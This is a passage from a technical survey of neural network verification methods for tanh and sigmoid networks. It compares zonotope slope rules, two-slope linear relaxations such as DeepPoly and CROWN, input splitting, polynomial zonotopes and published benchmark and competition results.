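If x₀ and u₀ both lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives x₂ the range [−3, 3]. With shared symbols, u₀ and any network errors it contains cancel, giving the correct range of [−1, 1].

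A loose approximation in the first layer also makes the second layer's activations harder to approximate. For example, a second-layer neuron might compute tanh(h₁ − h₂), using the pair from the table. With min-range slopes in the first layer, its input interval is [−0.767, 0.767] and its smallest possible error term is 0.029. With minimax slopes, the interval is [−0.272, 0.272] and the smallest possible error term is 0.0016. This is about 18 times smaller because the error on a small symmetric interval shrinks with the cube of its width. The output bound is ±0.269 with minimax slopes in both layers and ±0.645 with min-range slopes in both, compared with a true range of ±0.197.

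However, shallower slopes in later layers shrink the errors from earlier layers more. On [−1, 1], a min-range line passes on 42% of an incoming error and a minimax line passes on 82%, though the min-range line adds a new error six times as large as the minimax line's. In a chain with one tanh neuron per layer, the min-range slope, unlike the minimax slope, always gives the exact output range.

Choosing all the slopes together is no longer a convex problem, for two reasons.

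Slopes from different layers multiply. In a chain of two neurons with slopes α₁ and α₂ and weights of 1, the input symbol reaches the output with a coefficient proportional to α₁α₂. This product is not convex in the slopes, because it is 0 at the slope pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) but 0.25 halfway between them, where a convex function could be at most 0.

Second, the first layer's slopes change the second layer's intervals [l, u], which in turn change its error terms. The best error term is not always a convex function of l and u, so this dependence can introduce further local minima.

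The output bound is still convex in the slopes of any single layer if the verifier fixes the slopes of the other layers and keeps the intervals it has already proved for later layers. Those intervals remain sound when the slopes change because they contain every value the real neurons can take. A verifier could therefore improve the slopes one layer at a time, although it might stop at a combination that is not the best overall.

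Gradient descent on all the slopes at once is not guaranteed to find the optimum either, but it can help. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* on a network that applies the same ReLU layer repeatedly until its values settle. Their verifier, Craft, treats the repetitions as successive layers and can give each one its own slopes.

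They used a network with 87 hidden values, the first 100 test images of handwritten digits, and perturbations of up to 0.05 per pixel. The results with different amounts of slope tuning were:

| Slope tuning | Images certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 7.8 s |
| 60 gradient steps over 20 repetitions | 27 | 13.9 s |
| 200 gradient steps over 40 repetitions | 30 | 17.5 s |

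Craft tuned slopes only for images it had already come close to certifying. An attack failed to change the label on 75 of the 100 images, so at most 75 could be certified. Tuning raised the number of proofs by a quarter but left most of the gap to 75. The experiment changes only the slopes, but it uses ReLU, so it is weak evidence of how much tuning would help with tanh.

### Measurements on trained tanh networks

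We found no published experiment that runs one verifier on a range of tanh networks and changes only the slope rule. The closest is a comparison by Koller and colleagues, who computed one network's output set with their secant slope and again with DeepZ's min-range slope. The secant set did not intersect the unsafe region, which proves the property, while the min-range set overlapped it and left the property unproved. This is a single chosen example, so it shows that the slope can determine whether a proof succeeds, but not how often this happens.

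The secant slope has come into wider use without such a test. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes another zonotope verifier that uses it for the sigmoid. The larger experiments on tanh and sigmoid networks either compare whole tools or report results for only one.

In 2018, Singh and colleagues tested what their verifier DeepZ could prove using zonotopes with the min-range slope. They took the first 100 test images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), and allowed every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount.

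On images of digits, DeepZ proved 74% of the properties for both a fully connected sigmoid network and its tanh counterpart, at perturbations of up to 0.03. Singh and colleagues had trained both networks, each with 3,010 hidden units, on images altered by an attack. On convolutional networks with 4,804 hidden units, at perturbations of up to 0.1, DeepZ proved 82% for sigmoid and 33% for tanh. Running times averaged at most 35 seconds for the fully connected networks and 22 seconds for the convolutional ones.

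The gap between 82% and 33% is consistent with the difference in the error terms. On the input interval [−1, 1], the min-range error is 0.034 for the sigmoid and 0.342 for tanh. But the two networks have different weights, so their input intervals also differ, and the tanh network may simply be less robust.

The photograph results are harder to interpret. DeepZ proved 82% of the properties for a sigmoid network and 46% for a tanh network, but the two networks were trained against attacks that differed in strength by a factor of four. The text also gives the perturbation as 0.012, while the axis of the corresponding plot ends at 0.0012.

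*Cert-RNN* uses lines with the secant slope for tanh. It compares its method only with POPQORN, which differs in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the slope.

The comparison of Cert-RNN with POPQORN used 1,000 correctly classified test examples per network, drawn at random. Each tool's certified perturbation for an example was the largest it could certify when only one time step was perturbed, taking the smallest value over all the steps. On eight plain recurrent networks that classify digits, Cert-RNN's average certified perturbation was between 1.3 and 1.9 times POPQORN's. On nine LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more complex memory cell, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.29.

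An LSTM multiplies sigmoid values by tanh values, and Cert-RNN compares two ways to approximate that product. A simpler version of the tool approximates the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately, which adds three error terms. The full version fits one pair of parallel planes to the whole product, which adds only one. Across the nine LSTMs, the full version certified perturbations 1.25 to 1.8 times as large as the simpler version did. This comparison within one tool supports the view that smaller error terms lead to tighter output bounds, although the two versions differ in more than the slope. The full version was also slower, taking 91 minutes instead of 21 on the deepest LSTM.

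Trapiello and colleagues tested their method on twelve feedback-control problems adapted from a 2021 verification competition. The systems were a single pendulum, a double pendulum, a car, a cruise controller and a mechanical oscillator, and a neural network steered each one. The verifier kept at most 200 noise symbols and ran on a laptop.

It proved eight of the properties, although for one pendulum problem the proof covered times starting at 0.516 seconds instead of 0.5. For three other problems it showed that the system definitely violates its limits. The slowest of these eleven runs took 21 seconds, and one run covered 20,000 time steps in 1.5 seconds.

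The remaining problem was a double pendulum with a wider range of starting states. The error part grew at each step until the verifier could neither prove the property nor refute it. Splitting the set of starting states into 20 pieces let the verifier prove the property in about five seconds.

These results show that affine forms can stay tight over long feedback loops, but they are weak evidence about how to choose the slope for tanh. Trapiello and colleagues don't state which activation functions the controllers use, and they run every problem with the same slope rules. The double pendulum might have needed fewer pieces, or no splitting at all, if each neuron's error term had been smaller.

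## Comparison with relaxations that use two different slopes

An affine abstraction keeps the activation between two parallel lines, αx + β − γ below and αx + β + γ above. Many verifiers drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. They use a linear relaxation, a pair of lines with

px + m(p) ≤ f(x) ≤ qx + M(q) for every x in [l, u]

where the slopes p and q may differ. As before, m(p) is the smallest value of f(x) − px on the interval and M(q) is the largest value of f(x) − qx, so each line is as close to the curve as its slope allows. Setting p = q = α gives the offsets β − γ and β + γ, so an affine abstraction is the special case with equal slopes.

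The region between two lines of different slope is not centrally symmetric, so an affine form with one new error symbol cannot describe it exactly. A verifier that uses two slopes therefore needs another way to carry bounds through the network.

### Backsubstitution

That other way starts at the quantity to be bounded and works back towards the inputs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, illustrate it for their verifier DeepPoly with a small ReLU network. Its first layer computes

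a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

and the next layer needs bounds on a + b. Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2]. DeepPoly bounds each ReLU from above by the chord and from below by either 0 or x, whichever encloses less area. Here the two choices tie and it takes 0, so 0 ≤ a ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, and similarly for b. Substituting the upper lines gives

a + b ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

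Substituting the lower lines gives a + b ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] because it loses the cancellation of x₂. The zonotope with the best parallel lines is 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, which has the range [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2].

For each ReLU, DeepPoly's shape and the one between parallel lines both have area 4, yet DeepPoly's gives the better lower bound. The parallel lines are better for bounding a − 0.5(x₁ + x₂), because they give its exact range, [0, 1], while DeepPoly's lower line only gives a lower bound of −1.

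In a deeper network, the substitution repeats layer by layer. Suppose the current upper bound contains the term c·f(x) for some neuron. The verifier replaces f(x) by its upper line if c is positive and by its lower line if c is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. It then replaces x by the weighted sum that defines it, collects terms, and moves to the previous layer. Once only network inputs remain, it sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the bound largest.

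This explains why the method runs backwards. The sign of c depends on later weights, which a forward pass has not reached yet. With parallel lines the sign hardly matters, since either choice turns c·f(x) into

cαx + cβ + |c|γ

The coefficient of x is cα in both cases, and the error enters as |c|γ, as it does when a zonotope's error symbol reaches the output. Backsubstitution with parallel lines therefore computes the same bound as a zonotope with the same slopes and intervals.

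Fast-Lin, a verifier for ReLU networks, uses backsubstitution with two lines of slope u/(u − l), the same slope as DeepZ. In a 2018 experiment on a network with 610 hidden units, Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin and up to 2.5 times as fast. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a framework that includes Fast-Lin as a special case. CROWN lets each neuron have its own pair of slopes, which gave larger certified perturbations than Fast-Lin.

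### Cost, memory and what each method returns

A neuron's lines depend on its interval [l, u], so backsubstitution has to run once for every layer, not just for the output. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026), which builds cryptographic proofs on top of CROWN, gives CROWN's running time as O(L²n³) for L layers of n neurons. The time to propagate a zonotope through a tanh network grows at the same rate. This takes only one pass, but each layer adds n error symbols, so the matrices get wider.

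The agreement is closer than the notation suggests. With n₀ inputs, the main matrix products for hidden layer k take

n²(n₀ + (k − 2)n) multiplications, for k ≥ 2

in a zonotope, and the same number in a backward pass. For six layers of 500 neurons and 784 inputs, this adds up to about 2.2 billion. Two different slopes double the cost to about 4.5 billion, because the upper and lower bounds then have different coefficients and need separate passes.

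The comparison is more favourable to the zonotope for ReLU. A ReLU neuron whose input stays on one side of zero adds no new symbol, so DeepZ's running time depends on how many neurons have input ranges that cross zero. Singh and colleagues observed that the running time rises with the size of the perturbation.

Backsubstitution needs less memory than a zonotope. After the sixth layer of the 6 × 500 tanh network, the zonotope has 784 + 3,000 symbols, and its generator matrix holds about 1.9 million numbers. Backsubstitution stores four numbers per neuron for the lines, 12,000 in total, and a working matrix of at most 500 × 784 entries. However, it reuses all the earlier weights and lines at every layer, whereas a zonotope verifier can discard each layer after processing it.

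A zonotope covers all the outputs at once, so the verifier can bound any weighted sum of them directly. Backsubstitution returns an upper and a lower linear function of the inputs for one chosen quantity, and each additional quantity requires another backward pass. A pass for a single quantity takes little computation compared with computing all the intervals.

### The tanh rules of CROWN and DeepPoly

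CROWN chooses its tanh lines with the tangent construction that also gives the minimax slope, but applies it once from each end of the interval. As Zhong and colleagues describe the rule, the upper line depends on three cases:

- If l < 0, CROWN looks for the line through (l, tanh l) that touches the curve at some τ > 0. If τ lies inside the interval, this tangent is the upper line.
- If l < 0 but τ ≥ u, the upper line is the chord between the endpoints.
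- If l ≥ 0, tanh is concave on the interval and every tangent lies above it. CROWN takes the tangent at the midpoint.

The lower line follows by reflection. If u ≤ 0, it is the tangent at the interval's midpoint. Otherwise, it is the line through (u, tanh u) that is tangent to the curve at a point left of zero, or the chord if that point lies outside the interval.

DeepPoly's rule needs no search for a tangent point:

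- If l > 0, the lower line is the chord and the upper line is the tangent at u.
- If u ≤ 0, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at l.
- If l ≤ 0 < u, both lines have the slope min(f′(l), f′(u)). The lower one passes through (l, f(l)) and the upper one through (u, f(u)).

In the last case, where the tanh neuron's interval crosses zero, the lines are parallel and identical to DeepZ's min-range abstraction, so DeepPoly gains nothing from being allowed two slopes. When l > 0, DeepPoly's lines meet at the right endpoint and enclose a triangle with half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. In all three cases the lines keep the output range exact.

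CROWN's lines can be parallel too. On [−1, 1], the tangent from the left endpoint is 0.816x + 0.055 and the tangent from the right endpoint is 0.816x − 0.055. These lines are the upper and lower edges of the minimax parallelogram, as they are on every interval symmetric about zero.

On [−1, 2] the two methods share only the lower line, 0.582x − 0.199. CROWN's upper line is still 0.816x + 0.055, because it depends only on the left endpoint. The parallelogram's upper line is 0.582x + 0.199. CROWN's is closer to the curve to the left of x = 0.616, where the two upper lines cross, but at x = 2 it reaches 1.687, compared with 1.362 for the parallelogram and 0.964 for tanh.

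### Comparing areas

Most methods for choosing two lines minimise the area between them. That area is the interval's width times the vertical gap between the lines at the midpoint, so the verifier can choose each line separately: the upper line should be as low as possible at the midpoint and the lower line as high as possible. For tanh this gives the following areas:

| Interval | Best two lines | CROWN | Minimax parallelogram | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
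|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 1.366 | 1.366 |
| [0.5, 2] | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.297 | 0.594 |
| [−1, 2] | 1.111 | 1.113 | 1.195 | 4.541 | 4.541 |
| [−1, 10] | 9.69 | 39.7 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 |

On the first three intervals, using a second slope reduces the area by at most 7%. The reduction is greater when the interval is both wide and lopsided, because tanh is then steep near one end and flat over most of the rest. On [−1, 10], the best parallelogram has 44% more area than the best two-slope relaxation.

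The last row also shows a weakness in CROWN's rule. The upper line is still the tangent from the left endpoint, with slope 0.816, and it reaches 8.2 at x = 10. A nearly horizontal line just below height 1 at the midpoint would enclose a quarter of the area. Kern and colleagues plot a tanh interval on which the starting lines of α-CROWN, CROWN's successor, enclose an area of 7.48, while the lines found by their own method, SLiR, enclose 4.54.

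### What "tightest" means

A small area at each neuron doesn't guarantee a tight bound on the output, for the same reason that a small error term doesn't. The sum and difference of two tanh neurons in the previous section are an example. Both neurons had the input interval [−1, 1]. On that interval, CROWN's lines are the minimax abstraction and DeepPoly's are the min-range abstraction, so CROWN gives the tighter bound on the difference and DeepPoly gives the tighter bound on the sum.

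Researchers have disagreed over which lines count as the tightest for sigmoid-like functions. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes VeriNet, a verifier whose designers use the area criterion, in its comparison. The paper uses a network with two sigmoid neurons whose inputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The property holds if a certain score difference is always positive.

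The lines that enclose the least area have slope 0.204 and bound the score difference to [−0.079, 6.073], which is too loose to prove the property. The tangents at the two endpoints have slope 0.105 and enclose far more area, but they give [0.177, 5.817], which does prove it.

The lines in each pair are parallel. The first pair is the sigmoid's minimax abstraction on [−2, 2] and the second is its min-range abstraction, so the example compares two choices of a single slope and does not show whether using two different slopes helps.

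The two published ranges are consistent only with output weights of about 7.0 and 0.9 in absolute value. The min-range slope gives the better result because the neuron with the larger weight dominates the score, so an exact range for that neuron matters more than cancellation between the two. Using the min-range slope for the dominant neuron and the minimax slope for the other would give about [0.30, 5.69], which is better than using either slope for both.

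Zhang and colleagues then compare three existing tools on 20 image classifiers, measuring the average perturbation each tool can certify. VeriNet did best on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, but the two differed by less than 3% on every network. The third tool, RobustVerifier, was behind on all 20, by up to 22%.

On intervals where the sigmoid is concave, VeriNet pairs the chord with the midpoint tangent, which has a different slope, whereas DeepCert pairs it with the tangent parallel to the chord, which gives the minimax abstraction. If that is the main difference between the tools, requiring parallel lines on those intervals worsened the results very little. The tools may differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that conclusion.

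Zhang and colleagues propose replacing neuron-by-neuron criteria with *network-wise tightness*, by which one set of lines is tighter than another if it certifies a larger perturbation for the whole network. The certified perturbation is the right quantity to maximize, but finding the tightest lines is a nonconvex problem. They solve it by gradient search for networks with one hidden layer, and prove that a neuron-by-neuron rule is optimal for networks with non-negative weights. In these provable cases, their tool NeWise certified perturbations up to 251% larger than existing tools did.

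The non-negative case is favourable because the min-range slope and even interval arithmetic already give exact output ranges there. The result doesn't show which lines to use when the weights have mixed signs, as they do in most trained networks.

### Tuning the slopes by gradient descent

Since no rule for a single neuron is best everywhere, a verifier can treat the slopes as parameters and adjust them to improve the output bound. α-CROWN does this with gradient descent. It computes the bound by backsubstitution, differentiates it with respect to the slopes, updates them and repeats. Every intermediate choice of lines is sound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

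For a ReLU whose input crosses zero, the parameter is the slope of the lower line. Any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU, and DeepPoly uses either 0 or 1. For tanh and a few other functions, α-CROWN uses relaxations its developers derived by hand. It breaks the remaining functions into simpler operations and relaxes each one, which can lose precision.

SLiR replaces the hand-derived formulas with a general one. It tunes p and q directly and computes the offsets m(p) and M(q) from the stationary points or, when these have no formula, from the stored envelopes. Kern and colleagues count 154 lines of code in SLiR for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

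Every slope gives a sound line, but many give looser bounds than necessary. An upper line steeper than any part of the upper edge of the curve's convex hull touches the curve only at the left endpoint once it is lowered as far as possible. Rotating it about that point to the hull's steepest slope brings it closer to the curve everywhere else while keeping it above the curve. Similar arguments rule out slopes that are too shallow and apply to the lower line.

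SLiR therefore limits q to the slopes of the hull's upper edge and p to those of its lower edge. For tanh on [−1, 2], q ranges from 0.071 to 0.816 and p from 0.420 to 0.582.

These limits show a flaw in DeepPoly's rule. On this interval its lower line passes through (−1, −0.762) with slope 0.071, well below the permitted range. The tangent at −1, with slope 0.420, passes through the same point, is also sound, and is higher everywhere else on the interval. DeepPoly could use this tangent instead without losing precision, whatever the later weights are. A zonotope verifier with the min-range slope can't, because its lower line has to stay parallel to the upper one.

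To keep each slope within its limits during the descent, SLiR writes it as

slope = smallest + (largest − smallest)·σ(θ)

and tunes θ, which can be any real number. The hull has to be recomputed at every step, since tighter bounds in early layers shrink the intervals in later ones.

Using narrower slope limits and tuning the slopes through θ both help. On a network with the activation 1 − exp(−eˣ), SLiR certified 32 of 100 images. Widening the limits to all slopes that the activation takes on the interval reduced this to 25, and tuning the slopes directly instead of through θ reduced it to 24. On networks with GELU and Swish, the same changes reduced the number of certified images by at most two.

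### Results on trained networks

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR and α-CROWN on 100 images per network, skipping any that the network already misclassified. The tanh and sigmoid networks have six layers of 500 neurons and classify digits, and the GELU and Swish networks are convolutional. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 for digits and 1/255 for colour photographs. SLiR first minimised the area at each neuron, and then both tools took 20 gradient steps for each side of the output bounds.

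| Network | α-CROWN before tuning | α-CROWN after | SLiR before tuning | SLiR after | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, digits | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 | not given |
| Sigmoid, digits | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 | not given |
| GELU, digits | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish, digits | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| GELU, photographs | 11 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 60 |
| Swish, photographs | 2 | 5 | 23 | 23 | 61 |

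The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

On the tanh network, SLiR's better starting lines let it certify six more images than α-CROWN without tuning, but only one more with tuning. α-CROWN took 18.5 seconds for all images without tuning and 3,579 seconds with it, while SLiR with exact stationary points took 201 and 4,953 seconds. Tuning doubled the number of images α-CROWN certified but made it nearly 200 times slower. SLiR's area minimisation achieved more than half of that gain in about a twentieth of the extra time.

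The starting lines can make a large difference. On the Swish digit network, α-CROWN, which breaks Swish into simpler operations, certifies 47 images after tuning, while SLiR certifies 76 without tuning. LinSyn and SOL, two earlier methods that fit fixed lines to the whole function, also certify 76. The gap is smaller for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-derived relaxation. Tuned SLiR took longer than tuned α-CROWN on both digit networks (5,794 seconds against 3,488 for GELU, and 5,860 against 3,959 for Swish).

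All these methods use two slopes per neuron, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the second slope contributes. It would need to include a tuned zonotope with one slope per neuron for comparison.

### Competition results

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs complete tools on shared benchmarks and equally priced hardware. A verifier that uses two slopes placed first in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each.

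| Place | Tool | Main technique for bounds | Score | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | two tuned lines | 2,344.0 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | mixed, including zonotopes and tuned lines | 2,278.6 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,813.6 | 1,586 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 878 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | CROWN, then α-CROWN | 665.3 | 544 |

The scores also include counterexamples, which earn as many points as proofs. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

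The ranking is weak evidence about slopes because α,β-CROWN also splits hard problems into cases, bounds each case separately, and adds constraints that tighten the bounds. SuperSimple uses two tuned lines without case splitting or added constraints. It looks for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each. It proved about a quarter as many properties as the winner, while PyRAT, which combines zonotopes with case splitting, proved almost three times as many as SuperSimple. CORA's score is low partly because it didn't enter every benchmark.

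The competition is even less informative about tanh. Most of its networks use ReLU, and the overview of the benchmarks lists sigmoid for four of them but doesn't mention tanh.

### Where parallel lines keep an advantage

Parallel lines are most useful when the network is part of a larger calculation that takes a set as input. In a feedback loop, for example, the affine forms of the network's outputs go directly into the physical system's equations, and their dependence on the state carries over to later steps.

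A verifier that uses two slopes has a lower and an upper linear bound on each output instead of an affine form. It can convert these bounds to an affine form by replacing each pair with a parallel pair that encloses it, but this loses the tightness gained from the second slope.

Alternatively, a two-slope verifier can treat the whole loop as one deep network and substitute back to the initial state at every step. This preserves the dependencies, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. A run of 20,000 steps, like the one that Trapiello and colleagues completed in 1.5 seconds, would require about 200 million single-step substitutions. DeepPoly can stop substituting at an earlier layer and use the intervals stored there, which saves time but discards the dependencies from before that layer. A zonotope verifier that caps the number of symbols keeps the computation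 per step constant and loses only the least important dependencies.

CORA's developers use zonotopes to verify networks, both standalone and in control loops, and to train them. Training benefits from the single forward pass because the verifier must compute output bounds for many inputs at every step.

Shared symbols also suit properties that compare several inputs or networks. VNN-COMP adopted a new format in 2026 that can express such properties, and PyRAT's developers say their tool can handle them because its zonotopes keep the relations between the inputs or networks. α,β-CROWN handles them without zonotopes. In the competition's second track, where four of the six benchmarks exist only in the new format, it scored the full 600 points and PyRAT scored 478.

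## Reducing the error that a single line leaves

For tanh on [−1, 2], any straight-line approximation has an error term of at least 0.199, and giving the upper and lower bounds different slopes reduces the enclosed area by only 7%. A verifier can use more computation to reduce the error by splitting the interval and handling each part separately, adding curved terms to the line, or keeping the line and using inequalities to cut corners off the parallelogram.

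### Splitting

The best line's error shrinks at least quadratically with the interval's width for smooth activations, so a single split already helps a lot. The gain depends on where the split is. For tanh on [−1, 2], the smallest errors are:

| Split point | γ on the left part | γ on the right part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 (midpoint) | 0.055 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.022 |

Moving the split from 0.5 to 1 does not increase the smallest possible error on the left piece, because that error depends only on the endpoint farther from zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) notes that 0 is the only reasonable split point for ReLU, but that the midpoint can be a poor choice for other functions. Its method optimises the split points once per network and stores them in a lookup table for reuse on every input.

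A verifier can split a network's input set by bisecting a noise symbol, for example by replacing ε₁ with 0.5 + 0.5ε₃ in one copy of the problem and with −0.5 + 0.5ε₄ in the other. For the neuron with input 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, the two copies have the input intervals [0, 2] and [−1, 1], with smallest errors of 0.141 and 0.055. These intervals overlap because ε₂ still varies over its full range. Bisecting ε₂ instead gives [−0.5, 2] and [−1, 1.5], with errors of 0.192 and 0.125, so ε₁ is the better choice here.

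Halving a neuron's interval this way requires bisecting every input symbol that affects it, which turns one problem into 2ⁿ problems for n inputs. If 784 pixels contribute equally to a neuron, bisecting one pixel's range narrows the neuron's interval by only 1/1,568.

A better slope can therefore avoid many splits. On short curved stretches, the min-range error is about four times the minimax error, so switching to the minimax slope reduces the error about as much as halving the interval.

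### Deciding what to split

Trapiello and colleagues use the affine forms to choose the next split. In the output's generator matrix, the columns for the input symbols show which inputs affect the output most, and the columns for the error symbols show how much of the output's width comes from approximation.

One splitting method divides the length of each input symbol's column in the output matrix by the length of its column in the initial matrix. It bisects the range of the symbol with the largest ratio, verifies both halves, and repeats with a part that still fails. Each split adds only one part to the total. In a feedback loop, the method first splits the part whose last violation comes latest, because fixing an early time step may do little for later ones.

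A verifier can measure the error part by taking the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. If this number is already small and the property still fails, splitting the input set further is unlikely to help, so the verifier can stop. It can also use this number to find the parts of the input set that affine forms describe poorly, and split those first.

Where the network is nearly linear, bisecting a symbol halves both column lengths, so the ratio barely changes and the rule may keep choosing the same input.

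The rule nevertheless worked well on a small tanh network that models a robot arm and has two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs. The task was to prove that the first output stays below a threshold. For each of five thresholds, the rule needed between 5 and 10 splits and less than 0.1 seconds. An exhaustive search showed that it never used more than one split above the minimum. At one threshold, only 18 of about 54,900 sequences of seven splits gave a proof, and the rule found a proof with eight splits. Because the network has only two inputs, though, this test is weak evidence of how the rule performs on image networks.

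Repeated splitting produces a search tree that grows exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes. Verifiers recompute the bounds after each split to close branches early. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

Many verifiers split the input range of a hidden neuron instead of the network's inputs. For ReLU, a split at zero leaves a linear function on each side, so finitely many splits remove all the error. Tanh isn't linear on any interval, so splitting tanh neurons tightens the bounds but can't guarantee an answer, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes. Splitting the network's inputs can settle a property up to any chosen tolerance for every activation, but it is slow with many inputs.

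Splitting a neuron also causes a problem for zonotopes. Restricting the neuron to z ≤ 1 cuts the zonotope with a plane, and the remaining piece is generally not a zonotope. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem for backsubstitution with two lines, where a basic pass cannot use the new constraint because it bounds each neuron independently.

### Replacing the line by a quadratic

A quadratic can follow a bend that a line has to cut across. The abstraction then becomes

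f(x) → α₂x² + α₁x + β + γε

and the forms contain squares and products of noise symbols. Trapiello and colleagues call such forms polynotopes, and other groups call the sets they describe polynomial zonotopes. These sets need not be convex, so they can also follow a curved output set more closely.

For ReLU on [−1, 2], Trapiello and colleagues use

0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125 + 0.125ε

The lower edge, 0.25x² + 0.5x, meets ReLU at 0 and 2, and the upper edge, 0.25(x + 1)², touches it at −1 and 1. The error is 0.125, which is 3/8 of the best line's error of 1/3.

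They prove that this ratio is the worst case if l < 0 < u and neither side of the interval is more than twice as long as the other. Write m for the longer side and s for the shorter one. Their two formulas then combine into

x²/(2m) + x/2 + m/16 + (m/16)ε

and the quadratic's error divided by the best line's error is (1 + m/s)/8. This is 1/4 for a symmetric interval and 3/8 when m = 2s.

The condition on the sides also makes the quadratic optimal. By Chebyshev's theorem, the best quadratic has an error that alternates at four points. If the right side is longer, the points are −m/2, 0, m/2 and m, and −m/2 lies in the interval only if s ≥ m/2. When s < m/2, the formula is still sound, but a line has a smaller error once m exceeds 7s.

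### Quadratics for tanh

Adding a quadratic term helps ReLU most on symmetric intervals, but it doesn't help tanh on them. On [−1, 1], the error of the minimax line for tanh alternates at four points, so no quadratic can improve on the line's maximum error of 0.0546. Because tanh is an odd function, the first extra term that helps is the cubic one. The best cubic on [−1, 1] has a maximum error of about 0.0045, twelve times smaller than the line's.

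A quadratic does help on lopsided intervals. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* fits one by regression: it samples tanh at ten evenly spaced points and chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared error. On [−1, 2] this gives roughly −0.155x² + 0.784x + 0.065. Its error compares with other choices as follows:

| Approximation of tanh on [−1, 2] | γ |
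|---|---|
| Second-order Taylor polynomial at the midpoint | 0.388 |
| Best line | 0.199 |
| Quadratic from regression | 0.110 |
| Best quadratic | 0.093 |

Regression does not bound the gap between tanh and the quadratic, so the verifier must then compute bounds on it. The gap's stationary points satisfy 1 − tanh²(x) = 2α₂x + α₁, which has no closed-form solution, so the method samples the gap on a grid instead. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and the slope of the quadratic lies between its values at l and u, which limits how much the gap can change between samples. If the grid is fine enough to keep that change below 0.001, adding 0.001 to the largest sample and subtracting it from the smallest gives sound bounds. On [−1, 2] this takes about 3,300 evaluations, compared with about 20 to find the best line's tangent point.

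### Why the number of terms grows

Squaring a form multiplies every term by itself and by every other term. A form with n terms besides its centre can have n(n + 3)/2 after one quadratic activation, not counting the error symbol. Ten terms become 65 after one activation and 2,210 after two. An image with 784 uncertain pixels gives 308,504 terms after one layer. Merging terms that contain the same product reduces these numbers, but the highest power still doubles with every layer.

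The terms also make ranges harder to compute. In the ReLU example, Trapiello and colleagues start from the input 0.5 − 0.5ε₁ + ε₁ε₂ and get

0.4375 − 0.375ε₁ + 0.75ε₁ε₂ + 0.0625ε₁² − 0.25ε₁²ε₂ + 0.25ε₁²ε₂² + 0.125ε₃

The exact range of this form is [−0.25, 2.25]. Finding exact ranges for every neuron would take too long, so verifiers usually bound each term separately, which here gives [−1.06, 2.25]. The best line would give [−0.67, 2], so the quadratic could pass a wider interval to the next layer even though its error term is smaller.

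Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues show the same effect for tanh on [−2, 2] in *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning*. Evaluating a degree-5 polynomial with interval arithmetic gives a range of ±4.306, although the true range is ±0.964, because the polynomial's terms alternate in sign and interval arithmetic ignores their cancellation. Splitting the interval into three parts and using a polynomial on each reduces the computed range to ±1.378. Since tanh is increasing, evaluating it at the two endpoints would give the exact range. A polynomial is worth using only if the verifier keeps track of how it depends on the inputs.

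Verifiers therefore limit the growth. Trapiello and colleagues cap the degree or the number of terms, merging the least important terms much as they do for affine forms. The polynomial-zonotope verifier treats each product that contains an error symbol as a new independent symbol. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden ReLU layers, it used quadratics in the first two layers and lines in the other four.

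The approach works well for small controllers. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* reports that the method verified six of seven control problems with tanh networks, each in 8 seconds or less. POLAR, another tool that uses polynomials, took 312 seconds on one of these six, but it also verified the seventh problem, in 3 seconds, which polynomial zonotopes failed to do.

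### Higher degrees

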